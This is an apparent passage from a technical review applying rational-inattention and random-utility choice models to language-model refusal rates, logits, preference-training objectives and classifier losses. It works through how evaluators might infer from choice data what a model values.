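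For the Shannon cost, the counterpart is the ordinary logit model with κ ln P(a) added to the utility of each output. In the running example, with κ = 1, this adds −0.60 to refusing and −0.80 to complying, so refusing gains 0.20 relative to complying in both states. The stakes change from 1.19 and 1.05 to 1.39 and 0.85, which raises the stake ratio from 1.13 to about 1.6, the ratio found at the outset by treating the refusal rates as pure random utility. Both ratios fit the data equally well. They differ only in whether they treat the tendency to refuse as part of what the system values (1.6) or as a default that saves attention (1.13).

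Changing the prior can distinguish the two explanations. If only 30% of requests are harmful and the system knows it, the Shannon refusal rates fall to 37% and 6%, as in the tangent-line solution. The refusal rates in the random utility model don't depend on the prior, so they stay at 80% and 30%.

Under the generalised costs, a chooser can also pick some options more often than others even when all their values are drawn from the same distribution. Fosgerau and colleagues simulate a choice among five such options, three in one group and two in another, where learning about one option also tells the chooser something about the others in its group. With a Shannon cost, which allows no such spillovers, each option is chosen 20% of the time. With spillovers, each option in the larger group is chosen about 22% of the time and each option in the smaller group about 17%. The chooser also finds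 the best option more often, 35.5% of the time instead of 28.3%. An evaluator who ranked the options by frequency would infer a preference from differences that come entirely from the structure of the attention cost.

In a second version of the paper, Fosgerau and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this construction. The Shannon model derives output frequencies from an earlier choice of signals, but this derivation no longer holds once the entropy treats options asymmetrically. Their chooser has to pick its output frequencies directly, and the cost applies to those frequencies. The posterior-separable population described above avoids this problem because each member's frequencies correspond to a definite plan for learning.

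### Unknown priors and shifting costs

The representative-agent argument also assumes that all members share a prior and that the evaluator knows it. Two econometric papers from November 2026 relax or replace some of the argument's assumptions but keep the Shannon form of the cost. Kristensen and Zhu divide each option's payoff into a part the chooser knows and a part it is uncertain about. Each part, and the unit cost of information, depends on observed characteristics plus an unobserved term. As in Allen and Rehbeck's work, the observed characteristics must be independent of everything unobserved.

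Kristensen and Zhu allow the chooser's prior to be wrong. If the researcher observes all of the chooser's characteristics, sufficiently varied choices identify even the prior. If choosers differ in ways the researcher doesn't observe, this result no longer holds unless the researcher assumes that the prior is close to the true distribution of payoffs. They also warn against confusing the prior with variety in the population. A prior of 30% harmful means that one chooser sees a 30% chance that a request is harmful, not that 30% of choosers face harmful requests.

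Changes in a known payoff can reveal the cost of attention. Suppose the evaluator adds the same bonus to every refusal, in units whose value to the system is known. With an attention cost of κ = 1, the system in the running example uses both outputs only while the bonus is between −0.59 and 0.46. Above 0.46 it refuses everything without examining the request, and below −0.59 it complies with everything. With κ = 2 and the same stakes, the range shrinks to between −0.37 and 0.23, because the system stops examining requests at smaller bonuses and penalties. As κ approaches 0, the range widens toward −1.19 to 1.05.

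With a Shannon cost, this would also recover the baseline stakes. The inversion formula gives both gains as multiples of κ, and the bonus at which the system starts to refuse everything determines κ. The representative-agent approach cannot do this because it does not specify the form of the cost. Outside the range, the system's choices no longer vary with the request, and Kristensen and Zhu note that such choices reveal very little about what produces them.

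*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* uses one source of variation that shifts payoffs and another that shifts the unit cost of information. It assumes that choosers know the distribution of their tastes but must use attention to learn where they fall in it. With two options, such as taking or refusing a job, the method treats the probability of taking the job at each wage as the distribution of a hidden threshold, like a reservation wage. The threshold's average, spread and other moments identify the payoff coefficients and the unit cost of information, and a further step separates out the distribution of tastes.

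The paper applies this to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The reward shifts the payoff, and the job description shifts the cost of learning what the job involves. Estimated information costs were close to zero when a description stated both the type and amount of work. At the estimated costs, workers took 2.62% of tasks on average, and the elasticity of this rate with respect to pay was 0.287. Halving the information costs in the model raised the rate to 8.90% and cut the elasticity to 0.068. With full information, the rate was 12.87% and the elasticity was 0.037.

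These results show that measuring preferences by how strongly choices respond to incentives can mislead. The simulated workers had the same tastes at every information cost, but those who knew least about the tasks appeared to care most about pay. Similarly, a language model that responds sharply to an offered bonus might value the bonus highly, or it might know little about the request. To tell which, an evaluator would need to vary how hard requests are to understand without changing what the outputs are worth, for example by making the wording more or less clear.

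### What the population is when the chooser is an AI system

In a market, the population is made up of people, but an evaluator studying an AI system has to decide what counts as a member. Each member could be a separate run, a different phrasing or a different persona.

Repeated runs of one prompt come closest to a single chooser. Only the random sampling differs between runs, so averaging over them mostly gives a more precise estimate of that chooser's own P(a|s). The sampling noise is a poor match for private tastes, because members of the population know their tastes before they decide what to learn, whereas a model that answers in one word samples its answer after it has processed the request.

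Different phrasings can act as members of the population with different attention costs, since some wordings make harm easier to recognise. The theorem applies to them only if the evaluator varies the attributes independently of the phrasing and the phrasing does not change how much each output is worth. Unlike shoppers, phrasings have no natural population. The evaluator writes them, and so decides which to include and how much weight each gets.

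Personas are the hardest case, because their values can differ. Gilg and colleagues found that an evil persona reversed a model's ranking of benign and harmful tasks. Even without such a reversal, pooling can produce a preference that none of the personas has. Suppose a cautious persona refuses 95% of harmful requests and 50% of benign ones, while a permissive persona refuses 65% and 10%. Both have a Shannon cost with κ = 1. The table shows the stake ratio an evaluator would infer from the pooled choices using the Shannon formula.

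| Share of runs with the cautious persona | Refusal rate, harmful | Refusal rate, benign | Inferred stake ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 71% | 18% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 1.13 |
| 80% | 89% | 42% | 1.50 |
| 100% | 95% | 50% | 2.04 |

An equal mix of the two personas reproduces the refusal rates of the running example. The inferred ratio of 1.13 suggests a system that minds the two mistakes about equally. But one persona minds wrongful compliance twice as much as wrongful refusal, and the other minds wrongful refusal 1.5 times as much as wrongful compliance. With a different mix of the same two personas, the evaluator would reach a different conclusion about which mistake the system minds more.

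Pooling the choices also lowers the estimated attention cost. The personas' own costs average 0.16, but the pooled frequencies imply a Shannon cost of only 0.13, because some of the difference between the personas looks like random error. Allen and Rehbeck's theorem still holds here, since it allows private tastes that vary with the state. It guarantees a representative agent with some D̄, but not one with a Shannon cost or any other posterior-separable cost.

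This is easier to see when systems can also ask for clarification. In the earlier example, a system never asks if asking is worth 0.70 to it, and never complies if asking is worth 0.71. An equal mix of these two systems refuses about 36% of requests, complies with 23% and asks for clarification on about 41%. A single chooser with two states and a posterior-separable cost would use all three outputs only if its payoffs were exactly balanced. An evaluator could therefore reject posterior separability for the pooled data even though it holds exactly for every system in the mix.

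By contrast, in *Satisficing, Aggregation, and Quasilinear Utility* (2020), Allen and Rehbeck analysed records of shoppers' purchases and found that every individual was a satisficer, someone who settles for a good enough option instead of the best one, yet the combined data fitted an exact representative agent. An AI system's pooled outputs may therefore pass a test of optimal choice even when its individual runs fail it.

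In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv require a representative agent to have preferences with the same structure as the population's, not just to match its choices. They show that such an agent exists only under strong restrictions. Individual utilities must be linear in what people receive and additively separable in any parameter that describes how people's preferences differ. So an agent that reproduces the average refusal rates of a population of personas may not be one we could sensibly describe as having their kind of values.

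If members respond differently to the attributes, even the cross-effect ratio can fail to match any member's preferences. Suppose that adding a source of help lowers compliance with harmful requests by 0.10 for one persona and 0.02 for another, while adding a warning lowers refusals by 0.01 and 0.05. In an equal mix, the average falls are again 0.06 and 0.03, with a ratio of 2. But the first persona values a source of help ten times as much as a warning, and the second values it less than half as much. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) handles such differences by holding each member's responses to the attributes fixed while averaging over the remaining private terms. This gives a separate representative agent for each pattern of responses, but the researcher still has to find out how common each pattern is.

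Average welfare can hide similar differences. *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, by Dubé, Joo and Kim, shows that a broad class of random utility models has a representative consumer that can always be used to measure total welfare. But *Welfare Evaluation in a Heterogeneous Agent Model* (2015) finds that when prices change unevenly, some consumers gain more than others, and no feasible income transfer can share the gains equally. In the refusal test, a source of help worth 2 on harmful requests would initially be worth 0.95 per request to the cautious persona and 0.65 to the permissive one, because the cautious persona refuses more of them.

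A developer who wants to predict the total number of refusals across all traffic can use pooled choices, provided the test contains the same mix of personas and phrasings as the traffic. Pooled choices are much less useful for judging whether some persona would willingly help with a harmful request, because a rare persona barely changes the average. For that, the evaluator would have to estimate each persona's preferences separately, using repeated runs to measure its refusal rates.

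## How a language model's output probabilities map onto the choice model

A language model can answer the same request differently on different runs because it picks its words partly at random. The chooser in a rational-inattention model instead always takes the output that looks best, so its choices vary only because its information does. Before applying these models to refusal rates, an evaluator needs to know how much of the variation comes from random word choice and how much from imperfect information.

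### Logits, softmax and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If u_i is the logit of token i,

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

and the model draws its next token with these probabilities. The operator sets τ, the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates differences between the scores, and as τ approaches zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token. A very high temperature makes all tokens about equally likely.

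Suppose a system answers with a single token, "refuse" or "comply". On every harmful request, the logit for refusing is 1.39 higher than the logit for complying, and on every benign request it is 0.85 lower. At a temperature of 1, these differences give the refusal rates in the running example. The table shows what happens when the operator changes only the temperature.

| Temperature | Refusal rate, harmful | Refusal rate, benign | Stake ratio from the logits | Stake ratio from the Shannon formula |
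|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 1.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 16% | 1.64 | 1.37 |

The Shannon formula gives a different stake ratio in each row, although the model and its scores are the same. Under the formula, every mistake comes from imperfect information, but this model's scores always favour the right output, and it makes mistakes only because its outputs are sampled.

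Sampling also undermines NIAS, which assumes that the system takes the best output given its beliefs. If a model's logits lead it to refuse 51% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones, reading the logits as utilities gives a stake ratio of about 0.009. NIAS would wrongly exclude this ratio because it rules out any ratio below about 0.02.

### Separating sampling from imperfect information

The simplest check is to set the temperature to zero. The system in the table would then refuse every harmful request and no benign ones. A system with the crude detector would still refuse 80% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones, because its mistakes come from the detector.

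Evaluators can't always do this. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had neither temperature controls nor logits for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They could still have used the next best check, which is to send each request twice. If every harmful request has an 80% chance of refusal, two runs on the same request agree 68% of the time, but if the system always refuses 80% of the harmful requests and never refuses the rest, two runs always agree. If the overall refusal rate is 80% and two runs agree 90% of the time, sampling would account for about 31% of the variance in refusals of harmful requests, and differences between requests for the other 69%.

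Some economic models include two sources of randomness in choices. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, tastes differ, so choices vary even when information is free, and a positive information cost adds mistakes. An evaluator could treat a language model similarly, with sampling noise in place of differences in taste, provided that the noise enters after the system has processed the request.

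This ordering is less clear for models that reason in text before they answer. In two runs, a model may focus on different details of a request, reach opposite conclusions, and give each answer with near certainty. The sampled reasoning then works much like a noisy signal, so some of the sampling variation reflects imperfect information. The evaluator can check this by keeping one run's reasoning fixed and resampling only the final answer. If the answer rarely changes, most of the randomness arose in the reasoning.

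### States as classes of prompts or as exact prompts

So far, the state has been the prompt's class, harmful or benign. The system reads the whole prompt but may fail to identify its class, which the choice model represents as imperfect information. With data in this form, the evaluator can compute revealed posteriors and bound the stake ratio.

The results then depend on which prompts the evaluator puts in each class, even when the system's values stay the same. Suppose the system refuses 95% of blatant harmful requests and 65% of disguised ones. An equal mix gives the earlier refusal rate of 80%. If three quarters of the harmful requests are disguised, the rate falls to 72.5%, the range NIAS allows shrinks from 0.375–3.5 to 0.41–2.55, and the Shannon ratio falls from 1.13 to 1.02.

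Alternatively, the evaluator can treat each exact prompt as a state. The system receives the full prompt, so it cannot mistake it for another, and all the randomness in a one-token answer comes from sampling. The evaluator can measure the answer probabilities very precisely, or compute them from the logits if the model's weights are public. This is a good way to predict what the system will do with a particular prompt, or to measure how much an extra sentence changes its answer.

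Letting utility differ freely from prompt to prompt is a poor way to distinguish values from mistakes. Suppose a system complies 90% of the time with a disguised request for a poison recipe. The logit gap is 2.2 in favour of complying, and that gap becomes the value of complying with this request. Nothing in the data could show that the system misread it. To call the compliance a mistake, the evaluator has to assume that disguised and blatant requests for poison have the same utilities, which means putting them in one class again.

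### Sorting long texts into a few outputs

Real answers are long, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A text of 100 tokens, each with a 90% probability, has about a 1 in 38,000 chance. Since exact texts rarely repeat, the evaluator has to group them into a few outputs, such as refusing and complying. The probability of refusing is then the sum of the probabilities of all texts that count as refusals.

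Several tokens in a model's vocabulary can spell the label "A", for example with and without a leading space, so Buchanan and Foster add up their probabilities. With long texts, the number of possible wordings can matter a great deal. If there are ten times as many ways to comply as to refuse and every text is equally probable, the system complies ten times as often. Reading this as a difference in utility gives a gap of 2.3 in favour of complying, although no text scores higher than any other.

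How finely the evaluator sorts the texts also affects what the choices reveal. Suppose the system in the running example gives flat refusals to 60% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, and apologetic refusals to 20% of each. The revealed probability of harm after an apologetic refusal is then 50%. If both types of refusal are worth the same to the system, NIAS requires refusing to be at least as good as complying at that probability, so the stake ratio must be at least 1. This narrows its range from 0.375–3.5 to 1–3.5.

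The same split is evidence against optimal attention, because a system that apologises when it is unsure has kept a distinction that does not affect its payoff. Either the distinction has no attention cost, or the two types of refusal have different utilities. If their utilities differ, the lower limit of 1 no longer follows.

### The system's own prior

Revealed posteriors depend on the system's prior, which is the probability it assigns to a request being harmful before reading it. Evaluators usually take this prior from the mix of requests in the test, but the system may have no information about that mix. If each request arrives in a separate session, the system gets no evidence that half of them are harmful. A system that has mostly handled innocent requests might have a prior of 10% or lower. The next table keeps the refusal rates at 80% and 30% and changes only the system's prior.

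| Prior probability of harm | Revealed by refusing | Revealed by complying | Stake ratios allowed by NIAS | Shannon stake ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.229 | 0.031 | 3.375 to 31.5 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 0.533 | 0.109 | 0.875 to 8.2 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.727 | 0.222 | 0.375 to 3.5 | 1.13 |
| 70% | 0.862 | 0.400 | 0.16 to 1.5 | 0.52 |

With a prior of 10%, the system's estimated chance of harm when it refuses is only 23%, so it must weight wrongful compliance at least 3.375 times as heavily as wrongful refusal. The Shannon ratio also rises, because the formula compares the refusal rate in each state with the overall rate that would occur if the system's prior were right. That overall rate is 35%, not the 55% in the test. The 80% refusal rate on harmful requests is much further from 35% than the 30% rate on benign requests, so the gains are 2.01κ and 0.23κ respectively.

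An evaluator who wrongly assumed a prior of 50% would conclude that the system puts about equal weight on the two mistakes, when it puts almost nine times as much weight on wrongful compliance. Telling the system in the prompt what share of requests are harmful might help, as might asking it for its own estimate, provided it acts on the number. The random-utility ratio of 1.6 doesn't depend on a prior, but only because that model assumes the system has full information about which requests are harmful.

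### Training that penalises distance from a reference model

A formula much like the Shannon choice rule comes up in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's comparisons of pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) writes the objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-reward answer every time.

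For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x,y), the best the model can do is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ÷ Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. An evaluator who has both models can therefore recover the reward up to a prompt-specific constant. The evaluator can tell how much more reward one answer received than another to the same prompt, but can't compare rewards across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any prompt-specific amount to the reward changes neither the optimal model nor the human comparisons the reward predicts.

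They used the formula to simplify training. Their model of human comparisons depends only on the difference in reward between two answers, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Developers can therefore train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested this on models with up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents the closed-form solution as the method's key idea.

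In the Shannon rule, P(a|s) is proportional to P(a) exp(u(a,s)/κ), so P(a) takes the place of the reference model. But P(a) is the same in every state and the chooser selects it as part of its best plan, whereas the reference model is fixed before training and its probabilities can differ from prompt to prompt. The two problems would be the same if developers had to use one set of reference probabilities for all prompts and could pick the set that led to the highest total, which would be the trained model's overall output frequencies.

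The formulas also describe different things. Developers know β because they set it, but κ is unknown. A trained model at its optimum may recognise a harmful request with certainty and still sometimes comply, because the reference model sometimes complied. If harmful requests become rarer, the trained model treats each request as before, while a Shannon chooser that knows about the change becomes less likely to refuse any given request.

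The next table shows how much the reference model matters. Each row assumes that training ended at refusal rates of 80% and 30% and that the models treat all requests in a class alike.

| Reference refusal rates, harmful and benign | Extra reward for refusing a harmful request | Extra reward for complying with a benign one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.39β | 0.85β | 1.64 |
| 55% and 55% | 1.19β | 1.05β | 1.13 |
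| 40% and 40% | 1.79β | 0.44β | 4.1 |
| 40% and 20% | 1.79β | −0.54β | none |

A reference model that is equally likely to refuse or comply gives the random-utility ratio, and one that refuses 55% of requests of every kind gives the Shannon ratio. In the last row, the model refused 20% of benign requests before training and refuses 30% afterwards, so training must have rewarded refusing them more than complying. Because the finished model still complies with most benign requests, an evaluator who looked only at its choices would conclude that it prefers to comply. That may well be true, but the evaluator would be wrong to infer that this stage of training rewarded compliance more.

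All this assumes that training reached its optimum. If refusing a harmful request earned an extra 3β, a model that initially refused 40% of the time should end at 93%. If training stopped at 80%, the formula would recover only 1.79β. The result wouldn't reveal the error, because the formula returns some reward for any pair of models that give every answer a positive probability. Rafailov and colleagues show that this form can represent every reward consistent with their model of comparisons. That makes it flexible enough for training, but it also means that a good fit isn't evidence that training reached its optimum. Even a correct result describes only how one stage of training scored answers, which may differ from what the finished system values.

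### Logits as utilities in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster treat the logits themselves as utilities, without using the reference model. This always works for a single prompt, because any set of positive probabilities is the softmax of some scores. The interpretation is informative only if the same utilities explain a model's choices across many prompts. They tested whether this holds on twelve models in June 2026.

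Each model chose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its risk, measured by standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of seven open-weight models directly and estimated the preferences of five proprietary ones mainly from repeated answers. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on six diagnostics.

| Diagnostic | What a model had to do | Range of scores |
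|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the labels on offer | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C after favouring A over B and B over C | 0.86–1.00 |
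| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios the same after the addition of a clearly worse third | 0.12–0.92 |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly, but the strength of their preferences depended on how the options were presented. Gemma 4 had the lowest independence score, 0.12. In a single comparison, that score would mean that adding a useless third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. The highest score, 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1, would mean a factor of about 1.2. Part of this gap comes from the size of the logits, because the score is based on absolute changes in log-odds, and Gemma 4's logits respond almost forty times as strongly to a portfolio's value as the smaller Llama's do. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the small Llama model to have logits four times as large, its independence score fell from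 0.95 to 0.50.

The failures of reflexivity come from a bias towards one position in the list. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, an open-weight model never picked the same position again after the labels were swapped. It did so 14% of the time when the choice involved a trade-off between return and risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had about equal fitted utility.

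A rationally inattentive chooser with a default would behave similarly, departing from it only when the gain was large enough. But so would a random-utility chooser with a fixed bonus for one label. The third portfolio is harder to explain by optimal attention, because adding an option that the chooser never wants should change nothing. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) offers a possible explanation. In its model, a chooser may find it hard to identify the options themselves, so it tends towards options with characteristics that are common in its surroundings and sometimes ends up with an inferior one it did not deliberately choose. Buchanan and Foster did not vary how hard the portfolios were to identify, so this explanation cannot be tested with their data.

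Their results therefore support random utility as a description of how a language model samples one answer, and are evidence against the standard logit model with utilities that stay the same when the menu changes. They are not evidence for inattention over random utility.

The estimated preferences also varied with the wording. All twelve models were risk-averse, and their estimated risk aversion differed between models by a factor of almost four. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact format, the small Llama model's estimate fell by a factor of 60. Gemma 4's estimate stayed within about 13% across three wordings. Letting four models reason before answering did not remove the position bias, and made it stronger in most of them.

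### A broader test of random utility

The logit is one random utility model. In a more general version, the chooser draws a complete ranking of the options at random and picks the highest-ranked one available. The rankings can have any probabilities, and the odds of choosing one option over another may change when a third is added. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) tested this version on two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

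The general model still restricts choices. An option that ranks first in a large menu also ranks first in any smaller menu that contains it, so adding options can never make an existing one more popular. More complicated inequalities follow from the same logic. For example, the probability that x is the best option in a menu D but worse than both y and z equals

P(x from D) − P(x from D with y) − P(x from D with z) + P(x from D with y and z),

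and so this sum can never be negative.

Chang and colleagues had each model choose from menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. They used 8,807 menus, made up of every pair, every triple and a 3% sample of the larger menus, and queried each model 2,000 times per menu with the watches in random order. They then measured the distance between the observed choice frequencies and the closest frequencies that a mixture of rankings could produce. With 18 options there are more than six quadrillion rankings, and existing methods did not finish within 24 hours. The new algorithm took about two minutes per model.

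Both models failed, with p-values that rounded to zero. The distance was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 14.8) and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (5.5 to 9.0). A constant tendency to pick the first watch cannot explain the failure. When the order is random, that tendency is the same as picking the highest watch in a random ranking, which the general model allows.

Rational inattention allows behaviour that the test rules out. Suppose the system in the running example can only refuse or ask for clarification, and asking is worth 0.65 in both states. With a Shannon cost and κ = 1, it refuses about 35% of requests and asks about the rest. If it can also comply, it never asks and refuses 55% of requests. Adding the option to comply makes refusing more common because it gives the system a reason to look more closely at each request.

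The rejection is therefore evidence against random utility. It is compatible with inattention but does not specifically support it, because other context effects can also make an option more popular when the menu grows. The data record how often each model chose each watch from each menu, but not how its choices varied with a fact it had to find out, so they cannot show whether it used its information well. With 2,000 queries per menu, even a small departure from random utility could have produced a p-value close to zero. The distances are more informative, but they only rank the two models and do not show how much the departures would matter in practice.

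### Utility Engineering

Other researchers have assumed random utility in order to measure what models value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a set of 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome a utility drawn from a bell curve with its own mean m and variance v, so that the model prefers x to y with probability

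Φ[(m_x − m_y) ÷ √(v_x + v_y)],

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. They fitted the means and variances to the choices and checked how well the result predicted other choices.

The fit improved as models grew more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of options contained a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes in more capable models. In the largest models, answers to open-ended questions matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

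These results are evidence of orderly preferences, but they favour neither random utility nor inattention, because Mazeika and colleagues used random utility to measure preferences and did not test it against a model with imperfect information. A large variance might mean that the language model's attitude to an outcome fluctuates, or that it finds the outcome hard to evaluate. More capable language models were also more decisive, which could reflect stronger preferences or a better understanding of the options.

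They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, which cancels a constant bias towards one label but makes a model that always answers "A" look exactly indifferent. The resulting 50% has nothing to do with utility or sampling.

This matters for the exchange rates that are their best-known findings. They estimate, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. An exchange rate is a point of indifference, and in Buchanan and Foster's data, an option's position influenced choices most near indifference. Averaging over the two orders removes some of that influence but none of the effect of wording.

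### Orderly choices without a stable utility

A model can choose consistently within one context and still have different preferences in another. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of products, one standard and one premium, and added a sentence about the circumstances of the purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the sentence suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Premium choices rose by 248% when the purchase was described as a treat instead of an ordinary one, and by 36% when the payment was described as coming from a gift card instead of a checking account.

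Within each context, the ten models whose logits were available behaved much as if they had a utility function. Doubling the premium product's relative price lowered its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised its share by 44 points. An evaluator who used only one context would have found an orderly trade-off between price and quality, and could easily have mistaken it for the model's own preference.

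Some of the sentences gave the models a good reason to change their choices. A buyer who wants to avoid overpaying presumably wants the cheaper product, so a model choosing for that buyer should respond. In the choice model, the sentence changed the state and not the utilities. The gift card is harder to explain this way, because the buyer could keep any unspent balance with either payment method.

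The results also did not fit the psychological theory that Sun and colleagues were testing, in which context makes people attend more to quality or more to price. Unlike in rational inattention, the chooser in this theory does not weigh the benefits of learning against the attention it requires. The theory predicts that sentences suggesting pleasure make choices less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence showed both changes.

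In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends testing consistency within a fixed role, because there is no clear reason for a model's answers to agree across roles. This makes a failure easier to interpret, but a pass applies only to that role. Passing also does not identify the model's objective, because many utility functions can fit the same finite set of consistent choices. In the refusal test, an evaluator could find that a system follows the Shannon rule perfectly under one system prompt and calculate a stake ratio of 1.13. The evaluator would have to repeat the test under other prompts to find out whether that ratio describes the system more generally.

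## Experiments that fit attention-cost models to trained classifiers

A stake ratio recovered from a language model's refusals is hard to check because nobody has an independent measure of what the model values. Image classifiers allow a partial check. Developers train a classifier to minimise a loss function, a formula that penalises each kind of error by a set amount. They know this formula and can retrain the classifier with a different one, so researchers can compare the utilities they recover from its outputs with the penalties used in training. The true label of each image is the state, so a classifier's test results are already state-dependent choice data.

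### Recovering a known loss from confidence scores

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, retrained CheXNeXt, a neural network that detects disease in chest X-rays, under several loss functions. They used 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3% were labeled as showing pneumonia. The network gives each X-ray a pneumonia score, a, between 0 and 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln(a) if pneumonia is present and −ln(1−a) if it is absent. They multiplied the first penalty by a weight β and the second by 1−β, setting β to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. At 0.99, which is close to the weight the network's developers had used, errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much as errors on other cases. Because training is partly random, they averaged each X-ray's scores across 96 trained networks at each weight. The experiment took about 1,800 hours of computing time.

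The ratio β/(1−β) plays the same role as the stake ratio in the refusal test. If γ is the posterior probability of pneumonia, the score that minimises the expected loss is

a = βγ ÷ [βγ + (1−β)(1−γ)].

With equal weights, the best score is the posterior probability. Otherwise, its odds are β/(1−β) times the posterior odds. At β = 0.99, an X-ray with a 1% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 50%.

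Suppose the system with the crude detector also reported a score for harm. The table shows the score it should report after a flag, when the chance of harm is 0.727, and after no flag, when the chance is 0.222.

| Weight on harmful requests, relative to benign ones | Score after a flag | Score after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 99 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

An evaluator who sees these scores and the true labels can calculate the weight exactly. For example, 72.7% of requests that score 0.89 are harmful. The score corresponds to odds of 8 and the actual rate to odds of 2.67, so the weight is 8 divided by 2.67, or 3. Refusals alone only narrowed the weight to between 0.375 and 3.5, because a system with two outputs can make the same choices even when its values change considerably. With a continuous score, any change in the weight changes the best output.

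Caplin and colleagues call the NIAS condition "loss calibration" in this setting. It requires that replacing every instance of one score with another would not reduce the loss. They sorted the X-rays into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with the share that had pneumonia. Caplin, Martin and Marx made the same comparison with weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022). In both studies the points lay close to the curve implied by the weight used in training. Reversing the formula also turned the distorted scores back into accurate probabilities.

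This is the clearest case in which behaviour matches a known training loss, but the match depends on three things. The first is the form of the loss. The formula holds for any class-weighted loss whose unweighted form rewards reporting the true probability, and an evaluator who could not assume such a loss would not know how to interpret the scores. Second, averaging over many networks probably helped, since single deep networks are often overconfident. Third, the evaluator has to know the base rate in the training data. A network trained with equal weights on data in which 56% of X-rays showed pneumonia would give the same scores as one trained at β = 0.99 on data in which 1.3% did. The evaluator therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether the network was trained to treat missed pneumonia as 99 times worse or was trained on data in which pneumonia was common. Developers use class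 weights both to reflect how serious each error is and to compensate for rare classes.

### Whether the loss changes what a network learns

Besides loss calibration, which concerns how a network uses its information, Caplin and colleagues tested two accounts of how the network acquires that information. Under capacity-constrained learning, there is a fixed set of things the algorithm could learn, and training selects whichever gives the lowest loss, which is close to the ordinary idea of training. Under costly learning, the algorithm behaves as if each way of learning also had its own cost, so it may not end up with the most informative one.

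To compare the networks, the researchers converted each set of scores into posteriors and calculated the best scores for every other loss. This gives the loss that each network's information would produce under each weight, once the scores are adjusted for that weight.

| Weight in the loss used for judging | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
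| 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

Training at 0.7 gives the lowest loss in every row. If learning were only capacity-constrained, each row would be lowest where the training weight matches the judging weight. A developer who cared 99 times as much about pneumonia cases would have got a lower loss by training at 0.7 and adjusting the scores afterwards. Caplin and colleagues reject capacity-constrained learning with a p-value of 0.001, although the differences are small. In the bottom row, switching from 0.99 to 0.7 reduces the loss by about 0.4%.

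Costly learning allows these differences as long as they satisfy the NIAC condition, which requires that trading information between losses cannot reduce the total loss. If the networks trained with weights of 0.7 and 0.99 swapped information, the loss would fall by about 5 hundred-thousandths under the 0.99 weight but rise by about 12 hundred-thousandths under the 0.7 weight, so the total would rise. The data satisfy NIAC for every such cycle, and Caplin and colleagues do not reject costly learning.

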